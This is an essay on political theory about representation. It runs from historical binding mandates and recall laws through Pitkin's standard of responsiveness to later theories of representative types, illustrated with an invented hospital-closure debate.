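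Bell's point about the legislature is good, and a consistent delegate theorist should accept it. An instruction has authority because it comes from the represented, and a party majority in a state capital is at best another set of representatives. His exception for hasty opinions is more doubtful, because it lets the senator decide which instructions to obey. Terranova traces the end of the practice chiefly to the Civil War, by which time people associated instructions with the South. State legislatures still send resolutions to Congress, but only as requests.

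### France in 1789 and the return of the mandate

French deputies arrived at Versailles in 1789 with *cahiers*, written grievances and instructions from the assemblies that had elected them. Many nobles had orders to insist that the clergy, the nobility and the commoners (the Third Estate) vote as separate bodies, which would let the first two outvote the third. When the Third Estate declared itself the National Assembly in June, these orders gave nobles a reason to stay away. The king annulled these restrictions on June 23. On July 7 Talleyrand, then a bishop, proposed that the Assembly declare binding mandates void. The next day, on Sieyès's motion, the Assembly decided there was nothing to debate, because absent or protesting deputies could not stop its work.

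Sieyès gave the theory behind France's rejection of binding mandates in September 1789, when he spoke of a "huge difference" between democracy, in which citizens make the laws themselves, and representative government. The constitution of 1791 said that deputies represented the whole nation and that nobody could give them a mandate.

In 1789, instructions mostly protected the old order, and the revolutionaries needed deputies who could break them. Later radicals wanted to bring back binding instructions, known as the imperative mandate. Paris assemblies briefly took up the idea in 1793, and it returned with the Paris Commune, the city government that Parisians elected in March 1871 after France's defeat by Prussia. In *The Civil War in France*, Karl Marx praised the Commune for making its councillors revocable at short notice. He also described a plan for a national assembly of delegates,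 each bound by their constituents' formal instructions. The army crushed the Commune in May, before anyone could try the national plan.

Lenin cited the Commune's example in 1917, and workers' councils in Russia and Germany used a similar structure. Workers in a factory elected a delegate whom they could replace at any time, and the delegates on the local council elected others to a higher one. Every delegate answered to the body directly below. This keeps instructions practical, since a factory can meet more easily than a province, but the workers' control weakens at each level. If every body decides by majority and the factories are equal in size, little more than a quarter of the workforce can control the local council, by forming a bare majority in just over half the factories. With one more level, about an eighth is enough. In Soviet Russia the right of recall stayed in the law, but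 the Communist Party chose the deputies, and voters who could not organize could make little use of the right.

### Binding mandates and recall in law today

Most democracies now have a free mandate, and many write it into their constitutions. Under Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law, members of the Bundestag, the lower house, are "not bound by orders or instructions". Article 27 of the French constitution makes any imperative mandate void. Under Article 67 of the Italian constitution, members of parliament serve "without a binding mandate". The usual justification, according to a Venice Commission report (2009), is that representatives act for the nation, whose will is different from that of local electors and superior to it.

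These rules protect legislators from their voters better than from their parties. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warned in PACE (2016) that pressure from party discipline may lead to a kind of imperative mandate. Serbia's 2006 constitution lets deputies irrevocably put their seats at their party's disposal. In their *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework*, the Venice Commission and ODIHR (the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) asked Serbia to repeal this provision. In both cases the instructions come from the party, while supporters of the delegate model want them to come from constituents.

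Binding instructions survive in Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, whose members vote as their state governments direct, although Germany forbids such instructions in the lower house. The usual explanation for the difference is that the Bundesrat represents governments, which can meet, agree on a position and change it within days.

Recall exists in more than 25 countries, by the Venice Commission's 2019 count, but the rules vary widely. Peru has used it most, with more than 5,000 procedures against local officials between 1997 and 2013. In Colombia, voters can remove mayors and governors under what the constitutional court calls a "programmatic mandate". Candidates commit to a program, and voters can remove a winner who abandons it without justification. This holds officials to their campaign promises but does not bind them to instructions voters give after the election.

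In the United Kingdom, 10 percent of constituents can force a new vote on their MP, but only after a criminal sentence, a long enough suspension from the House, or a conviction for false expense claims. If an MP votes against constituents' wishes, they have to wait until the next election to remove the MP. The Welsh Government's *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026* (2026) sets out a similar recall system for the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. It applies after a prison sentence of a year or less, or when the Senedd votes for a recall poll on the recommendation of its conduct committee. The system became law on April 27, 2026, but as of June the government had not set a date for the recall rules to take effect.

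American recalls are often broader. In November 2026 Californians approved Proposition 5, which requires separate elections to remove an official and to choose a replacement (Wolffe, 2026, *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*). Until then voters answered both questions on one ballot. The change should make it easier for voters to judge the official without weighing possible successors at the same time. Broad recall rules also encourage parties to use recalls against each other. In Taiwan in 2025, campaigners forced recall votes on 31 opposition legislators, and all 31 kept their seats.

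Members of the US Congress cannot be recalled, but Missouri once tried something close to an enforceable instruction. In 1996 its voters instructed their members to support an amendment limiting congressional terms. Any member who did not take all eight listed steps would have the words "DISREGARDED VOTERS' INSTRUCTION ON TERM LIMITS" printed beside their name on the ballot. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Cook v. Gralike*, holding that a state may not use the ballot to favor candidates who back its position. The majority cited the 1789 vote as evidence against a right to bind representatives. Justice Kennedy added that states could still make requests, and that the first Congress had not meant to forbid such requests.

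### Unforeseen matters, bargaining and disagreement

Suppose the hospital district has held a ballot and instructed its legislator to vote no. On the morning of the vote, the minister offers to keep one of the three hospitals open as an emergency unit, which the instruction did not cover. William Smith of South Carolina raised an early version of this problem in 1789, when he warned that members from distant states would have to vote before their instructions arrived. Phones have removed that delay, but constituents still need time to understand a new proposal.

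A delegate theorist can answer that the legislator should ask for a delay and, if that fails, vote for whatever best serves the reasons the district gave. If residents objected mainly to the long drive in an emergency, the offer may meet their objection. The legislator must then report back and accept correction. This approach works better when districts give reasons for their instructions, which they often don't.

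Delegates will use their own judgment on most of the hundreds of votes they cast, because no district can give instructions on all of them. This is consistent with the delegate theory as long as constituents can step in whenever they want to. A representative who knows facts that constituents do not, as Madison imagined, should usually tell them. The exception is secret information, for instance about a military threat, where even a firm delegate theorist may have to allow some discretion.

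Legislators also have to bargain. Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire said it might be absolutely necessary to give up instructions as part of mutual concessions, and Hartley feared that members with different instructions might never find a majority for anything. The best reply is to write instructions that leave room to bargain. Trade unions often give negotiators a list of aims and a minimum, then let members vote on the deal. The hospital district could likewise tell its legislator to accept nothing worse than two hospitals and a free bus service.

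If the other side knows a negotiator's minimum, it may offer exactly that and no more. But a firm limit can also help the negotiator, who can truthfully say that the people back home will not allow anything less. If every district sets a firm limit, though, there may be no bill that all of them can accept. Delegate theorists can reply that a bill ought to fail if enough districts reject it. This is a reasonable answer when existing law is tolerable, but a poor one in an emergency, when doing nothing may be worse for everyone than any of the compromises.

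The hardest problem is that constituents disagree. Theodore Sedgwick of Massachusetts asked how anyone would find out what a majority wanted in a state as large as his. Page replied that many places already instructed their representatives without difficulty. Postal and online ballots now make it easier to learn what a majority wants. Delegate theorists can accept that the minority loses a vote on instructions, as it does in an election.

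With more than two options, however, there may be no majority wish to follow. Suppose the district splits into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three hospitals | Two | One |
| B | Two hospitals | One | Three |
| C | One hospital | Three | Two |

Groups A and C prefer three hospitals to two, A and B prefer two to one, and B and C prefer one to three. Every option loses to another by two to one, so the instruction depends on the order in which the meeting votes. A delegate theorist can reply that elections with three candidates can go wrong in the same way, and nobody concludes that the winner may ignore the result. Districts can also fix the order of voting in advance. This is fair, but it makes the instruction partly a product of the rules, so a legislator has less reason to treat it as the district's settled wish. Turnout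 matters as well. If 200 people pass an instruction at a public meeting in a district of 60,000 voters, the legislator has good reason to ask for a ballot before obeying, and a delegate theorist should want one too.

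## Pitkin's analysis of the dispute

In 1967, Pitkin suggested that Burke's followers and the defenders of instructions, who had been arguing for almost two hundred years, were each right about part of what representing means. She opens Chapter 7 of *The Concept of Representation* with three claims. The first is that nobody can consistently answer the usual question, whether representatives should follow their constituents' wishes or their own judgment. The second is that the meaning of "representing" nevertheless fixes some of a representative's duties. The third is that these duties set only outer limits, within which people's answers will vary with their views of politics and human nature.

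Pitkin examined how people use the word "representation" and sorted the uses into four groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. In the formalistic sense, a representative is someone who gained the position by the right procedure, or whom the represented can punish or remove. In the descriptive sense, representatives resemble the people they represent. In the symbolic sense, they stand for those people, as a monarch can stand for a country without doing anything. In the substantive sense, they act for them. The dispute over instructions concerns the substantive sense, and the other three help little with it. The legislator in the hospital case won an election and may have grown up in the district, but neither fact settles how to vote on the bill.

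### Standing in for Jones

Pitkin used a small example to test the rule that someone acting for another person should do what that person would do if present. John Page's argument in 1789, that representatives exist because the voters cannot all attend, suggests a rule of this kind. In Pitkin's example, Jones is bad with figures, so he sends someone else to a financial conference to act for him. Faced with the decision himself, Jones "would throw up his hands in horrified defeat" and then probably choose badly, and nobody thinks the stand-in ought to do the same.

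The rule works even less well for a legislator with thousands of constituents. Copying them might mean voting as most of them would. But legislators also deliberate, bargain and make speeches, and Pitkin could not see how one person would do these things as if he or she were several hundred thousand people.

If representing Jones does not mean imitating him, the stand-in seems left with either doing what Jones would want or doing what is best for him. These options correspond to the delegate and trustee sides of the dispute.

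Jones is an easy case, however. He wants a good deal, which is also in his interest, and he chose the stand-in because he cannot recognize one himself. Suppose he had said before the conference that he wanted his money somewhere safe, and the stand-in then found a riskier investment that would probably earn more. Jones's weakness with figures would not justify ignoring his view of how much risk he is willing to bear. The hospital case is closer to this version, since residents may be wrong about the survival figures and still know what a long drive to the hospital would mean for them.

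### Why both sides are right

Now suppose Jones dictates every word and vote by phone. He is then more or less attending the conference himself, and the person in the room does little that a loudspeaker could not. Some mandate theorists accept this comparison and describe the representative as a mirror or a megaphone. Pitkin thought this description leaves out something essential, because a representative must really act.

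At the other extreme, the stand-in might ignore all of Jones's letters for years and sell his business over his protests. Jones may end up rich, but he is not acting through the stand-in. The stand-in is more like a small child's guardian, whereas Pitkin's account requires people to regard the represented as capable of acting and judging for themselves.

Pitkin wrote that the represented must be "both present and not present". They are absent because someone else acts, and present because they in some sense act through that person. Mandate theorists insist on the presence of the represented, while defenders of independence insist that the representative acts. Pitkin concluded that "both sides are right" as far as the dispute is about the meaning of "representation". The usual question of whether representatives should follow their constituents' wishes or their own judgment has no consistent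 answer, because choosing either side means dropping a requirement that is part of the concept.

One difficulty is that people also use the word "represent" for representatives who have no discretion over their votes. Members of Germany's Bundesrat vote as their state governments direct, and it sounds natural to say that they represent their states. Pitkin could reply that these members do act, since they are themselves ministers in the state governments and help decide the instructions they later follow. She could also say that the word has its formalistic sense here. Either reply seems adequate, but the example suggests that people apply the word to representatives bound by instructions more freely than her argument implies.

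The meaning of "representation" matters because elected politicians rely on the claim that a district acts through its representative when they tell opponents of a law that it is their law too. A legislator who ignores the district for years could not make that claim. Such a legislator might still be an excellent ruler, and Pitkin's argument does not show that overriding people is always wrong.

### The standard

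Toward the end of the book, Pitkin defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". The representative has to exercise judgment, and the represented have to be people who can judge and act for themselves. This makes conflict between them possible, but it should not be normal. When conflict occurs, the representative owes the represented an explanation. A representative who is persistently at odds with their wishes needs a good reason based on their interest.

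*Hanna Pitkin's "Concept of Representation" Revisited* highlights a passage in which responsiveness requires fairly little of representatives from day to day. The people they represent need not have expressed a wish, or even formed one, as long as they are capable of doing so. Once they express one, the representative should fulfill it "unless there is good reason (in terms of his interest) to the contrary". The rest of the time, Pitkin required only "a constant condition of responsiveness", meaning a readiness to respond. For example, most constituents have never thought about the rules for storing grain, so a legislator can vote on those rules without consulting anyone. If farmers complain about them at a meeting, the legislator has to be ready to listen and perhaps to change course.

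Representatives therefore have to justify refusing their constituents' wishes, but usually not granting them. Still, a representative who obeys can also fail the standard. If the evidence for closing the hospitals is overwhelming, a legislator who votes no only to avoid trouble has been responsive without acting in the district's interest.

The standard also limits which reasons can justify a vote. An MP who says only that the party wanted the vote, or that conscience required it, does not meet the standard, because neither reason concerns the constituents' interest. Burke could defend his votes on Irish trade in Pitkin's terms, since he argued that Bristol would lose nothing by them. But he defended the law relieving Catholics on the ground that voters cannot authorize a member to oppress people, which would hold even if Bristol lost by the law. Read strictly, Pitkin's formula does not allow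 this reason. The best reply is probably that the formula describes what it takes to represent people, and that representatives also have other duties, so a member can be right to refuse to persecute anyone, whatever the constituents' interest.

### The duty to explain

The representative has to explain why the constituents' wishes conflict with their interest. For example, the representative could tell them that the figures they were given left out patients who died in the ambulance, which they can check. Saying only "I have studied the matter carefully" would not explain the conflict.

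Pitkin treated accountability separately, as a matter of the institutions that let constituents punish a representative, chiefly by voting the representative out. The duty to explain does not depend on that threat, so a retiring legislator owes the same explanation as one who faces a close election.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has since described more exactly what giving an account can involve. In narrative accountability, as she calls it, the explanation runs one way, as when the US Supreme Court publishes its opinions. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions, and they may discover that they no longer agree about what they are trying to achieve. Pitkin's standard seems to require the deliberative kind, at least on important matters, because a representative who only issues statements is poorly placed to respond. Timing matters for the same reason.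 An explanation before the vote gives constituents a chance to show that the representative is mistaken, while a later one can only help them judge the representative.

### Two legislators and the same vote

Two legislators from neighboring districts, Moreno and Hale, both vote to close local hospitals against the wishes of most of their constituents.

Moreno has voted as her district wanted on nearly everything else for three years. Before the vote she holds two public meetings, publishes the survival figures, and admits that older residents will have longer journeys. She says she will vote no if ambulances cannot reach the outlying villages within twenty minutes. Someone at a meeting points out that the figures come from a city, so she asks the ministry for figures from rural areas. These are weaker but still favor closure, and she votes yes. Many residents are furious, but by Pitkin's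 standard she has represented them, because the conflict is isolated, her reason concerns their interest, and what they told her could have changed her vote.

Hale says nothing about the hospitals. Over the next two years he votes to merge the schools, end the evening bus service and sell a public forest, each time against a clear majority in his district. He cancels his public meetings and answers letters with a standard reply saying he has the district's long-term interest at heart. Even if he turns out to be right every time, he still falls short of Pitkin's standard. The district is better off, but he is governing it and no longer representing it, because nothing the residents said could have affected what he did.

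The standard is harder to apply to a legislator who overrides the district as often as Hale and explains each decision as well as Moreno. In chapter 7, where Pitkin argues that both sides are right, she writes that there must be "no serious persistent conflict" between representative and represented, which seems to exclude this legislator. Her later definition forbids persistent conflict only where the representative lacks a good reason, so it allows this legislator. The later version fits better with the idea that constituents' wishes can be mistaken. But there is a case for the stricter one, because after ten careful explanations of why the district was wrong, it is difficult to see in what sense the district is acting at all. It seems reasonable to require a better reason for each further conflict than for the one before.

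The standard leaves a lot of room between Moreno and Hale, as Pitkin intended. It rules out only the extremes, where a representative may never use discretion or never has to answer to constituents. The choice among the remaining positions depends on what she called "metapolitics", a person's ideas about what political questions are like, how capable rulers and citizens are, and the nature of people and society. The district would need an expert more than a representative if planning hospitals were as technical as designing a bridge, and it could settle the matter by ballot if hospitals were as much a question of taste as the color of the town hall. Burke thought that politics was mostly reasoning and that few people did it well, so he belongs near the independence end. Someone who shares Elbridge Gerry's confidence in what ordinary citizens know will want a representative to give way more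 often, and both views are consistent with the meaning of "representation".

### When wishes and interests come apart

The standard works only if representatives can usually satisfy both of its parts at once. Pitkin thought they could, because people assume that "normally a man's wishes and what is good for him will coincide". This is plausible for much of life, since people know their own circumstances and most of them want things that are good for them. So when a legislator and a district disagree, there is probably a mistake that one of them could find. The residents may have been misled about the survival rates, or the legislator may have overlooked the road that floods in winter. A sensible representative will check both possibilities before the vote.

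If voters' wishes often diverge from their interests, persistent conflict with their representative is no longer a useful sign of bad representation. Suppose a coastal district badly needs a sea wall that will cost a great deal now and prevent a disaster in forty years. Most voters are over sixty and would rather have lower taxes. A representative who takes the interests of the whole district seriously will be at odds with them on every budget, while one who flatters them will never have a conflict to explain. Judging the two by conflict would wrongly make the first look worse. Representatives would also again have to choose between wishes and interests, a choice Pitkin had hoped to show was usually unnecessary.

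The American representatives who nearly always obeyed instructions on economic development are some evidence that conflict is rare, at least on everyday business. But their obedience doesn't show that what they and their constituents agreed on was good for the constituents. Showing that would require some way of telling what was good for them.

### Objections to the standard

Pitkin never gave an adequate way to identify objective interests, as the political theorist Suzanne Dovi complained in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on representation. This matters because Pitkin's standard uses interests to define both what representatives should pursue and when they may refuse their constituents' wishes.

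The philosopher Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, offers a reply on Pitkin's behalf. On his reading, people's genuine interests are distinct from what anyone, including the people themselves, believes they are. Representatives and constituents can both judge those interests, both can be wrong, and neither has the last word. A responsive representative therefore acts on their best judgment of what is good for constituents, admits that it may be mistaken, and lets constituents challenge it. A representative who claims to put constituents first but ignores their criticism is not responsive, even if the representative happens to be right about their interests.

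This is a good answer to the charge that the standard is empty, because people can see whether a representative listens to criticism without first agreeing on what the district's interest is. For example, Moreno asked for the rural figures, while Hale canceled his meetings. But responsiveness does not help anyone decide whether closing the hospitals was right, and Fossen says it gives no criterion for settling who appropriately represents whom. It may also be easy to fake, since a legislator could hold meetings, take notes and thank everyone for coming without intending to change a vote.

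Fossen's reading also affects how to interpret constituents' silence. In one passage Pitkin wrote that the representative should act so that the represented person "does not object to what is done in his name", which might suggest that nobody has a complaint until somebody objects. Fossen thinks she was concerned with how representatives treat objections, including ones people have not yet raised. This is the better reading, since constituents may be silent because they agree, because they never heard about the vote, or because they have given up.

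Other critics object that the standard is vague. Pitkin did not say how much conflict is persistent. When most British MPs rejected assisted dying in 2015, the public had favored it for some thirty years, but MPs and the public may have agreed on most other issues. Whether the conflict was "serious" and "persistent" depends on whether one counts years or issues. She also did not say who decides whether a reason is good. If the representative decides, Hale can meet the standard by approving his own reasons. If the constituents decide, a reason is good only when they accept it, so the representative is a delegate who may try to persuade them but must then follow their wishes.

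The usual defense is that Pitkin set out to give outer limits and did, since people can recognize that Hale exceeded them without agreeing on exactly where. On who decides, Fossen's account implies that nobody does once and for all. The representative acts on a reason, constituents and rivals attack it, and the argument continues after the vote. That works in a legislature with regular elections and a free press, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who has to know today whether a particular decision counts as the district's own.

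Looking back on her book much later, Pitkin was modest about how much an analysis of the word "representation" could achieve. She saw an "inescapable paradox" in its core idea, that something absent is still present in some way, and thought the idea too vague to help much in sorting out the concept's many uses.

A different objection is that constituents don't share a single interest. An article in Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, argues that where interests diverge a politician can at best "serve the many and betray the few", so representing a whole constituency is impossible. If young families near the main road in the hospital district gain from the larger hospital while pensioners in the villages lose, Moreno's explanation is a good one for the families but a poor one for the pensioners.

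Pitkin argued that political representation is a feature of the whole system of government, and that no single legislator has to match each constituent's preferences. The pensioners may have other legislators, parties or associations to speak for them, and they can try again after the next election. This makes the standard more realistic but less useful for judging individual legislators. Hale could say that another legislator was listening to his district even if he was not. Legislators probably have to be answerable for how they treat their own constituents, and the system for those whom any one legislator disappoints.

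### Whether representatives create the wishes they follow

Pitkin wrote that the represented must come first and that the representative must respond to them, "rather than the other way around". Constructivist theorists think she was wrong because representatives help to shape who the people they represent are. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objected that Pitkin concentrated on the representative and took the represented as given. He thought the delegate and trustee conceptions had the same flaw, since both assume "a fixed, knowable set of interests" for the representative to follow or protect.

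Saward argues that would-be representatives make claims by describing a group of people in a certain way and presenting themselves as the right person to act for such a group. They then see whether an audience accepts the claim. It can fail, as when the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, depicted the public as deeply concerned about immigration in the 2005 British general election and the result did not support him. The audience can always reply, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But a claim that succeeds can change how people see themselves and what they want.

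This is a serious problem for a standard that relies on constituents' wishes. Suppose a legislator spends a year telling the hospital district that its people have always cared more about saving lives than about convenience, until most of them say so in the polls. The legislator then votes for closure and has no conflict with constituents to explain. A rival who spent the year talking about a community that looks after its own might have produced a majority against closure. "Following the district's wishes" then means little more than following whoever campaigned best. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, describes a similar problem in research on public opinion. Researchers expect democratic governments to respond to people's preferences, but find that those preferences depend heavily on context.

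Fossen's reply starts from two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents a client before the court by acting for the client. In the closing speech, the lawyer also represents the client as an innocent bystander, that is, portrays the client that way. Acting for someone involves two parties, the representative and the represented. Portraying involves three things, namely the portrayal, the person portrayed, and the description it gives of that person. A painting can likewise portray Churchill as a fragile old man, and a viewer can agree that it shows Churchill but deny that he was fragile.

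Fossen accepts that whatever representatives do gives some impression of the people they represent, but denies that acting for people is therefore a kind of portraying. When the lawyer cross-examines a witness, the questions give the impression that the client would benefit if the jury distrusted the witness. But nobody would say that the lawyer represents the client "as cross-examining the witness", because the lawyer is the one asking the questions.

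The distinction matters in politics because people can accept one claim and reject another. Fossen imagines the spokesperson of a retirees' association who says that the elderly deserve their pensions and that the government should therefore not raise the retirement age. An opponent can question the spokesperson's right to speak for the elderly. The opponent can also accept that right but deny that the elderly are treated unfairly, or argue for the opposite policy. Similarly, the hospital district's legislator may be its rightful representative and still be wrong that its people care more about survival rates than about distance.

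Fossen can then agree with Saward that portrayals shape people. A king who sees a majestic portrait of himself may begin to carry himself majestically, yet the portrait was of him before he changed. Fossen reads Pitkin's claim that the represented come first to mean that representatives have to justify what they do by the interests of the represented, who owe them no such justification in return. That can be true even if the representative has influenced what constituents want. A legislator who talked the district into closing its hospitals still has to show that closing them was good for the district.

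This answers the charge that Pitkin's standard assumes fixed wishes that exist before politics begins. In practice, though, a representative who succeeds in persuading constituents never visibly conflicts with them, so manipulation will escape notice if people treat conflict as the sign that something needs explaining. The standard therefore must also require that constituents formed their wishes with other views available and a real chance to object. Fossen's account suggests a similar condition, since he holds that a political system becomes more representative by encouraging challenges than by getting people to acquiesce.

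### Phillips and Dovi on responsiveness and autonomy

The political theorist Anne Phillips thought responsiveness was the most important part of Pitkin's definition. In her view, representatives will almost certainly disagree with constituents about the constituents' interests, and they count as representatives because they remain ready to respond. But she thought this was not enough for groups that politics had long excluded, such as women and ethnic minorities. No election program covers everything, so representatives always use some discretion. On questions that no party has yet taken up, a legislature without members of the excluded group may not notice that there is anything to respond to. If nobody in the hospital debate has ever depended on a village bus, the problem of getting to the new hospital may not come up.

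*Hanna Pitkin's "Concept of Representation" Revisited* reaches a similar view from the idea of readiness to respond. It argues that citizens are represented only if they feel that someone would defend their interests against a threat, and that having representatives who resemble them is one source of that confidence. This differs slightly from Pitkin's requirement that representatives be ready to respond, because a charming legislator could make people feel secure without being ready to do anything for them.

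Dovi's reading of Pitkin starts from the autonomy of representatives and constituents, meaning their ability to judge and act for themselves. Representatives keep their autonomy by deciding according to their own understanding of constituents' interests, as in the trustee view. Constituents keep theirs because their preferences influence how people evaluate the representative, which preserves part of the delegate view.

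This division only works if constituents can still make up their own minds, so Dovi adds that representatives must protect the capacity of the represented to authorize them and hold them to account. This requirement is more definite than Pitkin's own wording. Moreno may vote for the closures against the polls, but she may not hide the rural figures, tell residents that the vote is next month when it is tomorrow, or support a bill that postpones the next election until the anger has passed. Each of these would be wrong even if closing the hospitals were plainly in the district's interest. Dovi nonetheless holds that telling whether a representative has violated anyone's autonomy depends on objective interests, which brings back the difficulty of identifying them. That difficulty hardly matters in the clearest cases. A legislator who lies about the date of a vote takes away the district's chance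 to object, and we can see this without a theory of the district's interest.

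## Whose good, whose judgment and which sanctions

Burke's trustee served the whole nation, decided by his own judgment, and refused to change a vote to save his seat. Later writers tended to group these three traits together and to define the delegate as the opposite on each. Rehfeld argued in *Representation Rethought* that they are separate choices, so a representative can agree with Burke about one and disagree about another.

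### Three choices and eight types

A representative's aim, which other political scientists call the focus of representation, is either the good of everyone or that of a part, such as a district. The source of judgment is whoever decides what would serve that good, whether the representative, constituents or someone else. A legislator who votes as a panel of doctors advises relies on other people's judgment as much as one who follows the polls. Responsiveness, in Rehfeld's narrow sense, is how far the prospect of a sanction, usually losing office, changes what the representative does. Pitkin's readiness to respond doesn't require fear of sanctions.

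Judgment and responsiveness are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same vote. Suppose two legislators, Ortiz and Lund, see polls showing that residents oppose a bill to close hospitals, and both vote against it. Ortiz has concluded that residents know better than she does what they need. Lund still thinks the closures would be good for them, but he doesn't want to lose his seat. If the bill comes back after both have decided to retire, Ortiz votes no again and Lund votes yes. The older distinction between following wishes and following judgment would miss this difference because it classes both as delegates.

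Two options on each of three points give eight types. The examples below are invented and keep to the hospital debate.

| Whose good | Whose judgment | Effect of sanctions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Own | Weak | A retiring legislator votes for the plan she thinks will save the most lives in the country |
| Everyone's | Own | Strong | A legislator in a marginal seat backs that plan until it threatens his re-election |
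| Everyone's | Someone else's | Weak | A member with a seat for life wants the best plan for the country and votes as the medical academy advises |
| Everyone's | Someone else's | Strong | A member votes for the plan his party considers best for the country, knowing the party can drop him |
| The district's | Own | Weak | A retiring legislator votes for closure against the polls because he thinks local patients would gain |
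| The district's | Own | Strong | A legislator decides for herself what the district needs, but gives way when a campaign threatens her seat |
| The district's | Someone else's | Weak | A member votes as a local ballot directed, though he is leaving politics and nobody can punish him |
| The district's | Someone else's | Strong | A member votes as a local ballot directed, and would face a recall if she didn't |

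Burke belongs in the top row, and a representative under an imperative mandate belongs in the bottom row. Most legislators fall between the types, particularly on sanctions, since nearly all elected officials want to stay in office.

If "trustee" means someone who serves the good of all, a trustee can take instructions. A town that depends on an arms factory might decide that a new export contract would be bad for the country and instruct its representative to oppose it. A representative who obeys serves the nation, but relies on the town's judgment of what the nation needs. Likewise, if "delegate" means someone who serves only the people who sent them, a delegate can use independent judgment. A district might send a lawyer to the capital to get whatever she can for it, and let her decide what is worth getting.

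A district can also instruct its legislator to use her own judgment. She follows that instruction by making up her own mind, which sounds paradoxical but isn't, because the instruction settles only whose judgment she should use. If she later votes against the polls, residents can regret their instruction, but they can't complain that she broke it.

The distinction helps clarify criticism of representatives. Someone who complains that a member is "just a delegate" may object to the member's favoring one district or to the member's not thinking independently, and these complaints call for different remedies. Stronger national parties would probably reduce local favoritism, but they would also leave members less free to think for themselves.

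Rehfeld also claims that the three choices are not specific to representation, because anyone who makes law faces them. A king whom nobody authorized still has to decide whether to favor his home province, whether to trust his advisers, and whether to give way when the nobles threaten to revolt. A citizen voting in a referendum can consider the good of her town or of the country, and can rely on her own judgment or her union's. She is also more exposed to sanctions if the vote is by show of hands than if it is by secret ballot. A frightened king may do what his subjects want, so close agreement between a legislator's votes and her constituents' wishes doesn't prove that she represents them.

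This seems right about the choices, but less so about the reasons for them. A king who ignores his subjects' opinions may rule badly, but a legislator who ignores her constituents' opinions also loses the claim that the district acts through her, which Pitkin's standard was meant to protect. Rehfeld's distinctions therefore describe how representatives decide, but don't settle what they owe to the people they act for.

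### Mansbridge's four forms

Mansbridge (2003) had already tried to get beyond two types in *Rethinking Representation*, which starts from research on how American legislators behave and describes four forms. In promissory representation, the traditional form, candidates make promises and then keep or break them. In anticipatory representation, legislators do what they think voters will approve at the next election, which may differ from what voters wanted at the last one. This follows from retrospective voting, in which people judge a government by how things have turned out. A legislator might vote to close the hospitals because she expects the new ambulance service to win residents over within three years. Burke similarly appealed to the opinions Bristol would hold in five years, but he was prepared to lose in the meantime.

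In gyroscopic representation, legislators rely on their own principles and common sense, as a gyroscope keeps its direction by its own spin. Voters look for legislators whose views they already approve of, rather than trying to influence them. In surrogate representation, legislators act for people outside their own districts. One of Mansbridge's examples was Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts who spoke for gay and lesbian people across the United States. Burke's virtual representation was a similar, older idea.

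Mansbridge considered all four forms of representation legitimate, but thought that the three newer ones need different standards. To judge whether a legislator kept a promise, one can compare their votes with what they told voters. To judge the other forms, she looked at the whole system. She asked whether legislators and voters educate each other between elections or legislators merely manipulate voters, whether voters can easily choose and replace gyroscopic representatives, and whether the legislature as a whole gives each group its fair share of attention.

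Rehfeld objected that these forms have the same fault he found in "trustee" and "delegate", since each settles only some of the three choices. A gyroscopic representative uses her own judgment and takes little notice of sanctions, but she might care about the whole nation or only about her district's farmers. "Anticipatory" mostly concerns sanctions and "surrogate" mostly concerns aim. The forms can also overlap, since a legislator who speaks for people elsewhere out of conviction is both gyroscopic and surrogate. This is a drawback if the purpose is to sort legislators into types and count them, but it matters less if the forms describe relationships, since one legislator can have different relationships with different people.

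Mansbridge argued roughly this in her reply. She described gyroscopic representatives in Rehfeld's terms, as relatively self-reliant in judgment and relatively unresponsive to sanctions. But she wanted an account of both sides of the relationship and of the system around it, and suggested replacing the idea of the trustee with a "selection model".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the selection model with the more familiar sanctions model. In the sanctions model, constituents assume that a representative's interests conflict with theirs, so they watch closely, reward good behavior and punish bad. In the selection model, the representative already has "self-motivated, exogenous reasons for doing what the principal [the constituent] wants", so constituents' time is better spent choosing the right person before the election than monitoring them afterwards. They still expect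 explanations. Mansbridge says she shares enough of the interests of her own senator, Elizabeth Warren, to prefer an explanation to a threat. She also accepts that real systems mix the two models, with selection at the core.

Economists reached a similar idea by another route. In Anthony Downs's 1957 model, candidates announce platforms and carry them out once elected. But Matsusaka (2025) explains that winners in this model have no reason to keep their promises. Models from the 1990s avoid this problem by assuming that voters ignore promises, judge candidates by their personal ideology, and expect them to pursue it in office. Downs's candidates are promissory representatives, while those in the later models are close to gyroscopic. Promises are then unnecessary, but only if voters can tell what candidates really believe.

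The forms of representation still matter in arguments about why democracy is valuable. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that representative government can avoid making some people the inferiors of others if citizens keep enough control over decisions. Bistagnino (2025) replies that Kolodny thinks mainly of promissory representation and overlooks the democratic value of the other forms. The reply is persuasive for gyroscopic representation, because voters who pick someone like-minded and can replace them have a kind of control. It is weaker for surrogate representation. A gay man in Texas could write to Barney Frank but could not vote him out, while a rich donor there could at least have stopped sending money.

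### Acting on people's wishes and showing what they would be

The philosopher Philip Pettit drew a different contrast, between responsive and indicative representation. A responsive representative does what the represented want because they want it, and would act differently if they changed their minds. An indicative representative resembles the represented closely enough that her decisions are evidence of what theirs would be, as a blood sample is evidence of what is in the bloodstream.

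Pettit's main example of the indicative kind was the citizens' assembly that British Columbia convened in 2004 to study its voting system. The province chose the members largely at random, and nobody instructed them or could vote them out, but there was reason to expect that other residents would reach similar conclusions after the same months of study. Almost every member backed a new voting system, but only about 58 percent of voters did in a referendum the next year, short of the 60 percent that the province required. The assembly was probably a better guide to what residents would think after studying the question than to their views at the time.

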